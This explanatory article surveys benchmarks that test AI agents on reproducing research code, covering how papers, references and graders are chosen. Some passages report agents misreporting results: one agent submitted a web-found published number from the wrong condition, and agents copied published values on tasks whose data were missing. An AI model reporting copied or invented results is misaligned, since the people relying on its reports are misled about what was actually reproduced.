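# Benchmarks that test AI agents on reproducing research code from public repositories

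## What does a research-code reproduction benchmark ask an agent to do?

A research-code reproduction benchmark is a set of tasks built from published papers and their code. In each task, an AI agent has to reproduce a result from a paper, such as the accuracy of a trained model. Depending on the benchmark, the agent runs the authors' code, repairs it, or writes some or all of the code itself. A grader then checks the agent's work. The best-known benchmarks date from 2024 or later. Most of the papers they use come from machine learning, with some from social science, medicine and biology.

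An *agent* is a language model that works in steps with tools. It issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, sometimes a hundred times or more in one task. The model only produces text, so software called a *scaffold* passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and keeps a record of the work. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code are scaffolds, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 are models that can run inside them.

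The code sits in a *repository*, a project's public folder of files and their history, usually on GitHub. Authors often keep editing a repository after the paper comes out, so a careful benchmark builder names a *commit*, which is one fixed version of it. Most repositories have a *README*, a text file that describes the project and may explain how to run it. Research code also relies on packages written by other people, called *dependencies*, and it may work with one version of a package and crash with the next. The usual solution is a *container*, which bundles the code with the right versions of everything it needs so that it runs the same way on another machine. Docker is the common tool for this, and a Dockerfile lists the steps for building a container.

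### One task, from prompt to grade

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built the 270 tasks in *CORE-Bench* from 90 papers whose code they had already managed to run. A typical question is "Report the test accuracy of the neural network after epoch 10" (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In the hardest version of the benchmark, the agent has to install what the code needs, find the script that trains the network, run it, and pick the right line from the output.

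Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, followed several agents through a question of this sort. The agent has to report a classifier's AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well it tells classes apart. The agent gets the original authors' code, data and README, but no container or ready-made command.

GPT-5.4, working in Codex CLI, ran the authors' demo script, which crashed for a reason unrelated to the research. The script used PyTorch, a neural network library, to load the data with 16 helper processes. These processes communicate through files called sockets, whose paths can be at most 108 bytes long, and the agent's working folder was nested so deeply that the socket paths exceeded this limit. The agent worked this out, set the number of helpers to zero and ran the script to the end.

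In CORE-Bench, an agent submits a small file, report.json, that pairs each question with a value. A short program accepts a value if it falls inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which one more run of the paper's code should land 95 times out of 100. The benchmark's builders compute this interval from three manual runs of the code. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary from run to run, so the range is usually very narrow. To pass a task, the agent must answer all its questions correctly. The program compares answers with the code's output, so an agent can pass even where the published paper has a different number.

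The same AUC question also shows that a score depends on the scaffold and time limit as well as the model. In a scaffold named CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 found that the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. Instead of repairing them, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition, which was wrong. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code computed the correct AUC but failed because it hit the 45-minute limit before the system collected its answer. Across the 39 tasks in the revised benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues measured 94.9% for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and 51.3% for the same model, at the same reasoning setting, in CORE-Agent.

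### From rerunning code to rewriting it

*Reproduction* means obtaining a paper's result using the code and data its authors released. *Replication* means obtaining the result using new code written from the paper's description. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, attribute roughly these definitions to Rougier and colleagues (2017) and list several competing ones. The Association for Computing Machinery's definitions also consider who does the work and with what experimental setup, and they add a third term, repeatability. Metrology, the science of measurement, treats reproducibility as the degree to which repeated measurements agree under recorded conditions.

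Some writers swap the two words. Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, wrote in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020) that Chris Drummond had used "replicability" for running the authors' own code, while Raff used "independent reproducibility" for working from the paper alone. In AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* (2024), the builders of CORE-Bench used "replication" for the larger task of running the experiment again, possibly with human subjects. The word in a benchmark's title is therefore a poor guide to the task, and it is safer to look at what the agent has when it starts.

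| The agent starts with | The agent still has to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and a prepared environment | Run a given command and find the result | CORE-Bench-Medium |
| Code and a README | Install the dependencies, work out the command, run it, find the result | CORE-Bench-Hard |
| Code with some functions missing | Write the missing functions and run the experiment | AutoExperiment |
| The paper only | Write the code and run the experiments | PaperBench |

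CORE-Bench-Medium mostly tests whether an agent can follow instructions. According to Inspect Evals' *CORE-Bench*, a version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the agent reads a file named REPRODUCING.md and usually runs one Docker command. At the easy level, the folder already contains the output of a successful run, and the agent only has to look things up in it. AutoExperiment's builders delete up to five functions from working repositories, a procedure called masking, and the agent writes them again. In PaperBench, the agent may not use the authors' code. It works in a container that, in Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, holds the paper as a read-only input and a separate folder for the submission. The first two rows of the table are reproduction, the last is replication, and AutoExperiment is somewhere between.

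Not every benchmark fits on one row. EXP-Bench withholds the paper but supplies a research question, an outline of the method and some starter code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts its tasks into tiers by what each paper's authors released. If they released code, data and trained model weights, the task is in the Run tier, and the agent only has to execute or evaluate them. If the weights are missing, it is a Retrain task, and the agent trains the model first. If the code is missing, it is a Reimplement task. One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting an image-and-text model. The agent must run its own experiment and match SharpZO's 79.42% accuracy on a standard image test set, within a tolerance. The argument for this design is that benchmark builders who keep only papers with working code can't learn how agents perform on the rest. That seems right,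 but the tiers therefore contain different papers, so a difference in scores between two tiers reflects the papers as well as the missing files.

### Why this is hard even for people

The Labor Dynamics Institute's *Assessing computational reproducibility*, a guide for people who check manuscripts before publication, lists the steps as reading the README, obtaining the code and data, running everything, and comparing the output with the manuscript's tables, figures and text. The job is clerical in principle, but according to the guide it "quickly becomes more complicated".

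One of the CORE-Bench papers shows how. Its code imports a component named MultiSpreading from a package called network-diffusion, and the repository has no list of package versions. In 2024 an agent running GPT-4o installed the package and got version 0.14.4. The import failed, since the component works only with version 0.6. The agent searched the web for the right version and ran out of budget before it found one. A person with no more documentation than that could easily lose an afternoon the same way. In Siegel and colleagues' first tests the best agent solved 58% of tasks with the Docker instructions and 21% without them, on the same papers and the same questions. (Agents have since closed that gap. In 2026 the best one solved all 39 tasks of the revised hard version.)

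People were measuring the problem years before agents came along. Raff spent eight years implementing machine learning methods from scratch and reported 162 successes in 255 attempts, a little under two thirds. He excluded any paper where seeing the authors' code could have biased his attempt. His figure therefore reflects how well papers describe their methods, though Siegel and colleagues mistakenly list his study among those with code and data available. Raff emailed 50 authors with questions. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, so the replies may not explain the whole gap. Raff stressed in The Gradient that he made all the attempts himself, and he considered his success rate a lower bound.

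Arvan, Pina and Parde did have the code. They picked eight papers at random from those with a code link at EMNLP 2021, a large conference on natural language processing, gave each a fixed amount of time, and got two to run. The six failures make instructive reading:

- One repository had syntax errors, which were easy to fix, and then crashed after about an hour.
- Two had no usable indication of which files or functions produced the published results.
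- One needed a file of pre-trained word representations that was no longer online.
- One lacked a dependency and then mixed up data on the processor with data on the graphics card.
- One trained its model without trouble and failed at the last step, because the package that computes the score no longer worked.

Four of these six repositories had a README, a list of dependencies and the training scripts, which is everything a checklist would require. Arvan and colleagues wrote to all six repositories' authors. Only one exchange produced a fix, and it came too late for them to test.

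They also counted a paper as reproduced if they got any result at all. In one of the two papers that met this standard, a model with a published score of 33.2 scored 5.81 when they ran it. They attribute the gap to the very small training sample and random variation, which is plausible, but this attempt would have failed a benchmark that required a matching score.

Raff's 162 in 255 and Arvan's two in eight aren't directly comparable, because the papers, the time allowed and the definition of success all differ, so they aren't evidence that having code makes reproduction harder. *A tutorial on computationally reproducible research* cites a fairer comparison, in which 85 teams all worked on the same study. Teams with the original code matched the published numbers exactly 77% of the time, compared with 48% for teams without it, so code helps considerably but doesn't guarantee an exact match.

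Other studies had similar results. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found no installation instructions for 52.7% of papers with released code at ACL, another large language-processing conference. *A Dataset For Computational Reproducibility* (2025) collected 38 experiments from several fields, of which 18 ran with at least one of the software tools built for reproducing experiments. In the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, where volunteers try to reproduce recent papers, 28 reports covered papers with both code and data. Siegel and colleagues judged that 18 of those papers were fully reproducible.

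### What the tests are for

One purpose is to check science. An agent that can rerun a paper's code would let authors test their work before publication, and let journals and conferences test what they receive. There is some direct evidence that agents help. Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Working without an agent took 2.11 times as long, and 5 of those 25 attempts hit the three-hour limit, compared with none of the 25 attempts with an agent. The five people were co-authors of the study and so not neutral, but the difference is large.

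The other purpose is to measure how capable AI is of doing AI research. Most new experiments start from somebody else's method, and an agent that can't reproduce an old result is unlikely to produce a trustworthy new one. Salunkhe and colleagues note that people also discuss reproduction as a prerequisite for AI systems that improve themselves, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both report having agents run more of their experiments. The two purposes call for somewhat different benchmarks. People checking papers want to find the ones that fail, while people measuring agents mostly want papers that are known to work, so that they can attribute a failure to the agent.

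Either way, the builder of a benchmark chooses a paper, a reference, a target and a grader. The reference is the code or other material that counts as the correct version of the method. The target is the specific result that the agent must obtain, with its metric and setting. The grader may be a program, a person or another language model. In the AUC task above, the builders chose a paper whose code they could run themselves, and they used that code as the reference. The target was a single AUC value, and the grader was a program that checked whether the agent's number fell inside an interval.

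## How are papers and repositories chosen?

Benchmark builders need papers whose results an agent has a real chance of reproducing, but checking a single paper can take a person several hours. Siegel and colleagues write that the tasks should be realistically hard, yet building the benchmark has to be much easier than solving it. Builders therefore start from a large pool of papers, discard most of them with quick tests, and have people check the rest. CORE-Bench, RECLAIM and a newer benchmark, ReproBridge-Bench, all work this way, but they start from different pools and discard papers for different reasons.

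### CORE-Bench: 5,090 capsules to 90

Siegel and colleagues took their papers from Code Ocean, a website where researchers deposit code and data together with a working software environment. These deposits, called capsules, usually run with little effort, which made it practical to check many of them.

The builders downloaded the details of all 5,090 capsules. They kept three fields (computer science, medicine and social science) and two programming languages (Python and R), because they wanted to see whether an agent's accuracy changes from one field or language to another. That left 1,259 capsules from computer science, 270 from social science and 128 from medicine. Eight more criteria brought these 1,657 down to 90:

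- The capsule belongs to a publicly accessible paper and contains a README. Some capsules have no README, but Siegel and colleagues argue that most papers in the real world do.
- The code runs in under 45 minutes on Code Ocean's hardware, and the capsule is smaller than 10 GB. Both limits keep the benchmark affordable.
- A fairly simple command runs the code, and the outputs carry the names of figures, tables or files. Otherwise it is hard to write a question that has only one reading.
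- The results vary little from run to run, and the code also works on the builders' own machines, so each question has an answer that a person has obtained.

One rejected capsule computes a "spike probability" that came out as 0.42 the first time the builders ran it and 0.78 the second time, so no single value could serve as the right answer.

Of the final 90 papers, 37 are from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. CORE-Bench aimed for similar numbers from each field, so it kept about 3% of the computer science capsules and about 20% of the medical ones. It is therefore not a representative sample of Code Ocean, and does not claim to be. It states that many real papers would fail its criteria, and that the criteria are meant to make the tasks clear and a high score possible.

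### RECLAIM: 1,000 papers to 100

Salunkhe and colleagues started with papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rather than with packages that already ran.

| Papers left | What they are |
|---|---|
| 3,414 | NeurIPS 2025 papers with a copy on the preprint server arXiv |
| 1,000 | A random sample of these |
| 687 | Papers that a classifier agent could fully verify |
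| 620 | The same, minus papers with no experiments or with materials out of reach |
| 200 | A pool for human audit, spread across tiers and computing costs |
| 100 | The benchmark |

The classifier was itself an agent, the model MiniMax-M2.7 with ten tools. Most of the tools search GitHub or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The agent read each paper and its supplement, picked out the central claim, and looked for the paper's artifacts, meaning its code, data and trained weights. It also noted whether the data came from a standard public dataset. An artifact counted as available only if one of the agent's tools could reach it. Anything unpublished, or behind a paywall, sign-up form or permission request, counted as missing.

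A short program then used the findings to assign each paper a tier. Missing weights added 1 point, missing code added 2, and missing data added 3 unless the experiment used a standard dataset. Papers with 0 points went to the Run tier, those with 1 to Retrain, and those with 2 to Reimplement. Papers with neither code nor weights had 3 points but also went to Reimplement if their data were public. Papers whose data were unavailable were excluded.

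The tier names are slightly imprecise. SharpZO is in the Run tier, but the weights the classifier found belong to CLIP, the ready-made model that SharpZO adapts. An agent still has to adapt CLIP, which took 12.7 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) in the SharpZO paper.

Of the 687 verified papers, 33% fell in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. Another 5% had inaccessible artifacts, and 5% had no experiments. So at least 77% had public code. Some other counts are much lower. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one that found GitHub links for 19.5% of the papers at three 2024 conferences, but it covered only abstracts, and many authors put the link in the body of the paper or in the supplement.

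The 77% figure is also uncertain because it leaves out the 313 papers that the classifier couldn't fully verify, and people checked the classifier's verdicts only for papers in the audit pool. If messy releases are harder to verify, which seems likely, the true share is lower. Even if none of the 313 had any code, the share would still be 53%.

To fill the audit pool, the builders estimated how many H100-hours each target needs. An H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100, a GPU common in AI research. The builders drew about 67 papers from each tier, because a proportional sample would have left only about a dozen Reimplement papers in the final benchmark. Calculating a figure for the whole conference therefore requires reweighting the tiers by the shares above.

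The builders then checked the evidence behind every verdict in the pool. Because the absence of code is the hardest thing to confirm, they searched the web again, this time with GPT-5.5, for code the classifier might have missed. Two more agents looked for ways around each obstacle that seemed to rule out a Reimplement paper, which kept two papers from being excluded. The builders dropped papers that depend on a paid service and replaced three that needed more than 96 H100-hours. Only 20 of the final 100 papers stated their computing needs clearly enough to use directly, so the builders estimated the needs of the other 80.

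### ReproBridge-Bench: 742 papers to 36

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do better with a cleaned-up version of a paper's code than with the original. The builders started with the 742 accepted papers that the organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, singled out as Spotlights. They used an automatic filter to keep the 241 that had code and weren't purely theoretical, then picked 50 of those at random.

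They then removed 14 of the 50, leaving 36:

- Six lacked code or some other necessary artifact.
- Four needed too much computing. A paper failed this test if more than half of its main experiments each took over 100 H100-hours, or needed more than one machine with eight H100s.
- Four relied on closed models, meaning models available only through a company's paid service, for more than half of their main experiments.

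The first six are a warning about automatic filters, since all of them had passed the filter for code.

The filter may also have excluded papers that had code. It kept only 32% of the Spotlights, whereas at least 77% of RECLAIM's verified papers had code. Theoretical papers explain some of the gap but probably not most of it, since only 5% of RECLAIM's papers had no experiments. Much of the rest could be papers whose code links were in supplements and were missed by the filter.

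Wang and colleagues then filtered individual results. They listed 1,463 numbers from the papers' main tables, including only results for each paper's own methods and leaving out the older methods used for comparison. Five people tried to reproduce each number on separate servers. Wang and colleagues kept the 1,029 numbers that were compatible with what the five obtained. Of the 434 they dropped, 183 differed from the reproduced results, 186 came from code that didn't run because of defects or missing artifacts or dependencies, and 65 needed too much computing or access to restricted resources.

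Each surviving number is one task, so the papers carry very different weights. Two of them supply 82 tasks each, and one supplies three.

### What happened to Papers With Code?

Benchmark builders could once find papers through Papers With Code, a free website that listed papers with their repositories and ranked methods on leaderboards. According to Coursera, the site shut down in July 2025. That was before the papers in RECLAIM and ReproBridge-Bench appeared at their conferences.

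Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves data from Papers with Code, including a table of about 300,000 links between papers and code that is still useful for older work. Hugging Face's Trending Papers feed lists popular papers with their code.

Niels Rogge, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, announced a revival of Papers with Code in May 2026 in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*. He explained the method in *Reviving Papers with Code*, a Hacker News post under the name nielz_r. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and Rogge checks the results. At that point the site covered only high-impact papers, and by default it ranked them by how quickly their repositories were gaining stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks.

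Neither replacement is a representative list of recent papers. To get one, a benchmark builder has to look for each paper's code separately, as Salunkhe and colleagues did.

### Should papers that don't reproduce be left out?

Siegel and colleagues "did not see a need to include irreproducible papers" in CORE-Bench because the benchmark tests whether an agent can run a paper's code, not whether the paper's numbers are correct.

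Salunkhe and colleagues object that this leaves out ordinary releases, which is why RECLAIM has tiers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) object more specifically that Code Ocean capsules are a best case, because Code Ocean requires authors to supply a working environment. Packages in general-purpose archives are usually messier.

ReproBridge-Bench gives some idea of how much this kind of filtering hides. An agent that solved all 1,029 tasks would have reproduced only 70.3% of the results that the builders first selected, which came from well-regarded papers with public code. Wang and colleagues warn that their success rates are not a reproduction rate for the conference.

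One alternative is to include weak papers on purpose. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 112 social science papers, some of which reproduced well and some badly. Each already had a public report from people who had tried to reproduce it. The agent gets the paper, its code and data, and a list of its main findings, and has to score how well the findings hold up from 1 to 4.

This task is closer to what a journal would want from an agent. The best existing agent gave the right score 21.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Alizadeh and colleagues report that a version built specially for the task reached 36.6%. These results, for 2025 agents, are hard to interpret because an agent can miss the score either by failing to get the code to run or by running everything correctly and then misjudging how serious a discrepancy was. Alizadeh and colleagues similarly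 criticize the design for mixing up the quality of the authors' materials with the agent's ability. They also worry that an agent with access to the paper may steer its analysis towards the published results.

SocSci-Repro-Bench contains 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Its creators searched an academic search engine for 13 topics, such as misinformation and inequality, and took the top 25 results for each. Most came from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals. They kept papers with public data and with code in R, Python or Stata (a statistics program), then ran the code and dropped any paper whose code didn't produce at least two of the tables or figures in the main text.

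The researchers ran the code for each paper three times and wrote questions only about results that matched the paper every time. They rejected one result, from a study of vaccine misinformation on Facebook, that came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. Their rule is stricter than CORE-Bench's, which allows a range of values.

The finished benchmark has 221 tasks, and ten of them are impossible because the necessary data aren't public. The correct answer to those is "No Data".

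The researchers removed titles and authors' names from the materials, turned off web search, and told the agents which scripts to run and which to skip. They tested each agent three times. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task right for 35.8% of the papers, when given extra advice on repairing broken packages. With the same prompt as Claude Code, it averaged 47.2% of tasks. Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks, often because an R package was missing or because the code pointed to a folder on the original author's computer.

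Both agents initially got all ten impossible tasks right, though the questions mentioned "No Data" as an option. When the researchers also gave them the published papers, accuracy across all 221 tasks rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. On the impossible tasks, it fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the data were missing. If the benchmark had included only reproducible papers, giving agents the paper would have seemed only to help.

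Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged the agents to look for defensible analyses whose results came closest to the published ones. Accuracy on the impossible tasks was then 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. The researchers compare Claude Code's score with its original 100%, but the agents also had the published papers in this test, so the fairer comparison is with their scores when they had the papers but not this prompt. On that comparison, Claude Code rose from 63.3% to 70.0%, while Codex fell from 90.0% to 60.0%. Each agent gave only 30 answers, from three runs of ten tasks, so Claude Code's rise is a difference of two answers.

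The researchers also roughly tested the complaint about Code Ocean by running both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench, again with names and titles removed. Codex got 76.5% of the questions right, well above its 62.1% on SocSci-Repro-Bench. Claude Code got 88.9%, below its 93.4% on SocSci-Repro-Bench.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that both agents do somewhat better on Code Ocean's tidier packages. For Claude Code, this is true only when the score is the share of papers on which it answered every question correctly (81.0% on CORE-Bench and 78.0% on SocSci-Repro-Bench). That measure favours CORE-Bench, where an agent has fewer chances to make a mistake because there are about two questions per paper, compared with about four in SocSci-Repro-Bench. So the tidier packages seem to have helped the weaker agent, but there is little sign that they helped Claude Code, the stronger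 one. This evidence is only suggestive because the two benchmarks contain different papers and questions.

A set of papers that all reproduce is fine for comparing agents with each other. But a high score on such a set doesn't show that agents are ready to check papers for a journal, because an agent can score 100% on CORE-Bench without ever having to report that a paper doesn't reproduce. Adding some impossible tasks, as Alizadeh and colleagues did, takes little work and partly solves this problem.

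### How cost, popularity and paid services bias the sample

All three benchmarks leave out expensive experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues price an H100-hour at $2, so RECLAIM's limit of 96 H100-hours comes to $192, which is small compared with the cost of training a large model. They also choose the cheapest experiment in each paper that still supports its main claim.

RECLAIM filled its audit pool by dividing papers into bands by computing time and taking those that needed the least time in each band first. In the band under 8 hours, all 13 Retrain papers chosen had an estimated computing time of zero H100-hours, while the median among the 215 papers available was one hour. Because the bands reserve places for papers that need more time, the median paper in the pool needs 14.78 hours, compared with 3.95 hours for all eligible papers. Within most bands, however, the pool contains the papers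 that need the least time.

This probably inflates the agents' scores, since they did worse on RECLAIM's more expensive papers. It also makes the tiers harder to compare. Of the 12 papers in the most expensive band, eight are Reimplement and none are Run, so a low score in the Reimplement tier may be due to the size of the experiments as well as the missing code.

Favoring well-known work is a less visible bias. ReproBridge-Bench uses only Spotlights, and SocSci-Repro-Bench draws mostly on famous journals, many of which require authors to share data and code. A list ranked by GitHub stars would favor popular work even more. Well-known repositories have more users to report bugs, so they probably work better than average, and they are more likely to be in a model's training data. RECLAIM avoids this bias at the first step by sampling randomly. SUPER, a benchmark from 2024, goes further by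 deliberately using little-known repositories.

Few papers depend on paid services. Wang and colleagues removed four of their 50 papers mainly for this reason, and Salunkhe and colleagues found 15 such papers in their pool of 200. Salunkhe's group excludes them so that the cost of a run stays bounded and can be measured in GPU time.

However, these two filters removed some of the sample's most relevant papers for judging how well AI can do current AI research. Wang and colleagues dropped four papers mainly for computing costs, and at least three of them are about training language models. They dropped another four mainly for relying on closed models, and three of those are about AI agents.

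## Which code serves as the reference implementation?

After choosing a paper, benchmark builders choose a *reference implementation*, or reference. Most use *official code*, which the paper's authors released. Others use *community code*, which somebody else wrote and published, or pay an expert to write a solution. A builder can also delete part of a working repository, give the agent the rest, and keep the deleted part as the reference.

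A passing score means something slightly different in each case:

| Reference | If the agent passes | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Official code at a fixed commit | It got the same output as the authors' code | Whether that output agrees with the paper |
| Community code | It got the same output as somebody else's version | Whether that version is really the authors' method |
| An expert's solution | It got the same answer as one competent person | Whether other sensible choices give other answers |
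| Deleted code | Its replacement does the job on the chosen tests | Whether it used the paper, the surrounding code or its memory |

### The authors' own repository

Benchmarks usually use the official code as the reference because the authors know best what they did. This also keeps grading simple, although an agent can then pass by matching the code where it differs from the paper, as in CORE-Bench.

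Using a fixed commit of a repository protects a benchmark from the authors' later edits, but not from changes in the packages the code uses. Such a change broke the MultiSpreading import, so benchmark builders also need to record package versions.

Official code can also be faulty or incomplete. Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, tried to reproduce a method that makes image generators produce a wider range of people. The official training code didn't set a random seed, the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, and a bug stopped the image script from handling more than one image at a time. The original paper also claimed that ITI-GEN works with a second image tool, ControlNet, but the released code didn't include that part, so the reproduction team wrote it.

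The official implementation of GRU4Rec, a 2015 method for predicting which item a website visitor will click next, still works, but it uses Theano, a discontinued deep learning library. Many researchers therefore prefer someone else's version written with a newer library.

### SUPER: solutions written by hired experts

Some experiments have no published result, so Bogin, Yang and colleagues (2024) hired experts to produce the right answers for SUPER, a benchmark about getting little-known research code to run, described in *Evaluating Agents on Setting Up and Executing Tasks from Research Repositories*. The benchmark draws its repositories from the Papers With Code database, keeping only papers from 2021 or later that work with text. The median repository in the main set had 14 GitHub stars, compared with 12,557 in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for fixing software bugs.

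The builders wrote 45 tasks by hand, each about a single experiment. Where they could, they told the agent to use a dataset or model that the repository's documentation doesn't mention. They also shrank every experiment to run in at most ten minutes without a GPU, for example by loading only the first ten examples in a dataset. A model trained on ten examples is useless, but its score can still be used to check the agent's result. No paper reports that score, so the experts had to compute it.

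Bogin and colleagues found the experts on Upwork, a freelancing site, and tested them on a task that Bogin's team had already solved. For each real task, the expert submitted a notebook (a document that combines code with its output), the answers, the repository's commit, and the version of every package installed. Recording the commit and versions keeps the answer valid even if the repository or a package changes later.

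The experts also had to report every decision that the task left open. Suppose an experiment joins two pieces of text, and neither the instructions nor the repository specifies which symbol goes between them. An agent that picks a different symbol from the expert's may get a different score, and the benchmark would mark it wrong for a sensible choice. Bogin and colleagues therefore told the experts to use default settings wherever there were any, and added the experts' other decisions to the task's instructions. This is fair to the agents, but it removes some of the difficulty, because a researcher working with a new dataset has to make those decisions alone.

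The builders then reviewed each solution and ran it several times to check that its answer didn't change. They discarded solutions that wouldn't run in the benchmark's environment, such as those that needed a different version of Python. The remaining solutions are good evidence that each task is possible and its instructions are complete, but they provide no evidence about the paper's claims, since most of the work is making the code run on something new and small.

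SUPER has two scores. *Accuracy* is the share of the requested values that the agent gets right. The *landmark score* gives credit for progress. For each task, the builders picked two to six pieces of output that appear when a step has worked, such as a message that training is complete. They count how many of these the agent's commands produce. An agent that trains a model with the wrong settings can still reach the landmark for training, so a high landmark score doesn't mean the answer is right.

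Bogin and colleagues also made 152 smaller problems from the expert solutions. For each one, they removed one block from a notebook, such as the lines that resolve a conflict between packages. They then ran the earlier steps that didn't depend on that block and asked the agent to get the experiment working from there. They call this masking too, but they masked the expert's work in setting up the experiment and left the paper's method in place.

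The best agent of 2024 was GPT-4o in a scaffold named SWE-Agent:

| Set | Tasks | Accuracy | Landmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 45 | 16.3% | 36.8% |
| Masked | 152 | 46.1% | 74.9% |

These scores are now out of date, but the breakdown by type of problem is still informative. Bogin and colleagues found that agents solved 73% of the masked problems about running GPU code on a CPU, but only 27% of those about loading data. When GPU code fails on a CPU, an error message usually points to the line that needs changing, whereas to load data the agent has to read the repository and work out what format the code needs. Agents often skipped the reading and invented settings that didn't exist.

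SUPER's third set of 604 tasks has no expert answers, which makes grading less reliable. GPT-4o wrote the tasks from README files, and Bogin and colleagues judged 81 of the 100 they checked feasible. Because nobody solved the tasks, the grader only checks whether the main script ran for a minimum time without an error. When Bogin and colleagues tried this check on the masked problems, which do have answers, it agreed with the accuracy score 69% of the time. That may be good enough for developing an agent, the use they suggest for the set, but it's too unreliable for a final score.

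### AutoExperiment: deleting functions

Paying experts to write a reference implementation is slow. A benchmark builder can instead delete code from a repository and use the deleted code as the reference. If the repository worked before the deletion, at least one solution exists.

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built AutoExperiment, the benchmark in *From Reproduction to Replication*, from four papers that volunteers had already reproduced for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. They picked 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, that the experiments can't run without. For each task, they replaced the contents of one to five of these functions with an error message. The agent got the remaining code, the commands for running the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed.

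The agent passed only if every result it reported was within 5% of what the complete code produces. Tasks with one missing function had about six results to match on average, and tasks with five had between eleven and twelve. The builders shortened some experiments to save time, for instance by training for fewer steps. In a check on 92 attempts, about 96% of those that passed the shortened tests also passed the full ones.

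Success fell quickly when a second function was missing:

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

With five missing, most models solved almost nothing. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to move from running code to writing it. But scores would fall even if each function were no harder to write when others were missing. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of getting any one function right, and its chances on two functions are independent, it will get both right about 13% of the time. All four models did worse than this calculation predicts, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only slightly below it. So for most models, two functions do seem harder to write together than separately, but this effect is smaller than the full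 drop in scores.

The models also did much better with several tries. GPT-4o solved 35.3% of the one-function tasks on a single try and 48.2% in at least one of five tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31.8% and 42.2%. The five-try figures assume that someone can recognize the right attempt, which is hard for a researcher who doesn't have the grader's answers. When Kim and colleagues let each model choose among its own attempts, it achieved only part of the gain.

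GPT-4o solved 34.1% of the one-function tasks without access to the paper, almost the same as its score with the paper. Kim and colleagues examined the attempts and found that the agent could often infer a missing function from the code around it. The paper started to matter only when more functions were missing, and with four missing, GPT-4o solved none of the tasks without it. Passing a one-function task is therefore evidence that an agent can complete a program, but only weak evidence that it can turn a written description into code, which replication requires.

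### FrontierCS 2: beating the deleted code

A benchmark builder can also remove a paper's whole contribution, as *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) does with five papers from major conferences. It keeps each paper's datasets, evaluation code and baseline methods but withholds the method the paper introduced. The agent has to devise its own method and try to beat strong human results.

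In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. The tasks draw on 45 papers, two of which supply more than one task each. One task, a codebreaking challenge, isn't built from a paper's code. For the others, they found the code that implements the paper's contribution, deleted it, and left everything around it unchanged. The deleted code is the "human reference", which the agent never sees and has to beat.

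SVG-EAR, one of the papers, speeds up video generation by computing some parts of a slow step exactly and estimating the rest. The builders deleted the component that decides which parts to compute, along with the routines that do the computing and estimating, but left the function names so the agent could see where its code had to fit. To pass, the agent's version must take at most 96% of the time the authors' version takes, and its scores on three measures of image quality must stay within narrow margins of the original's.

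FrontierCS 2 requires agents to improve on the reference code, whereas AutoExperiment requires them to match it. An agent that restored the reference code word for word would fail FrontierCS 2 because its solution would take 100% of the reference time. FrontierCS 2 is therefore not strictly a reproduction benchmark, though it uses the same materials.

The agent has five hours and can submit between three and 100 versions, depending on the task. A separate program, the judge, scores each version on a set of practice tests. The agent then names one version as final, and the judge runs it on tests that include new cases, such as different random seeds or database queries. A run passes only if the final version beats the reference on every measure in all of these tests. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the deleted code, but it may remember some of it from training, since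 most of this code has been public for months or years.

Mang and colleagues tested 12 agents, with one run per task. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 58% of its runs, and every other agent passed fewer than half. Sixteen tasks had no passing run. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the public leaderboard had grown to 20 models by early December, with Claude Opus 5.5 still first at 28 passes.

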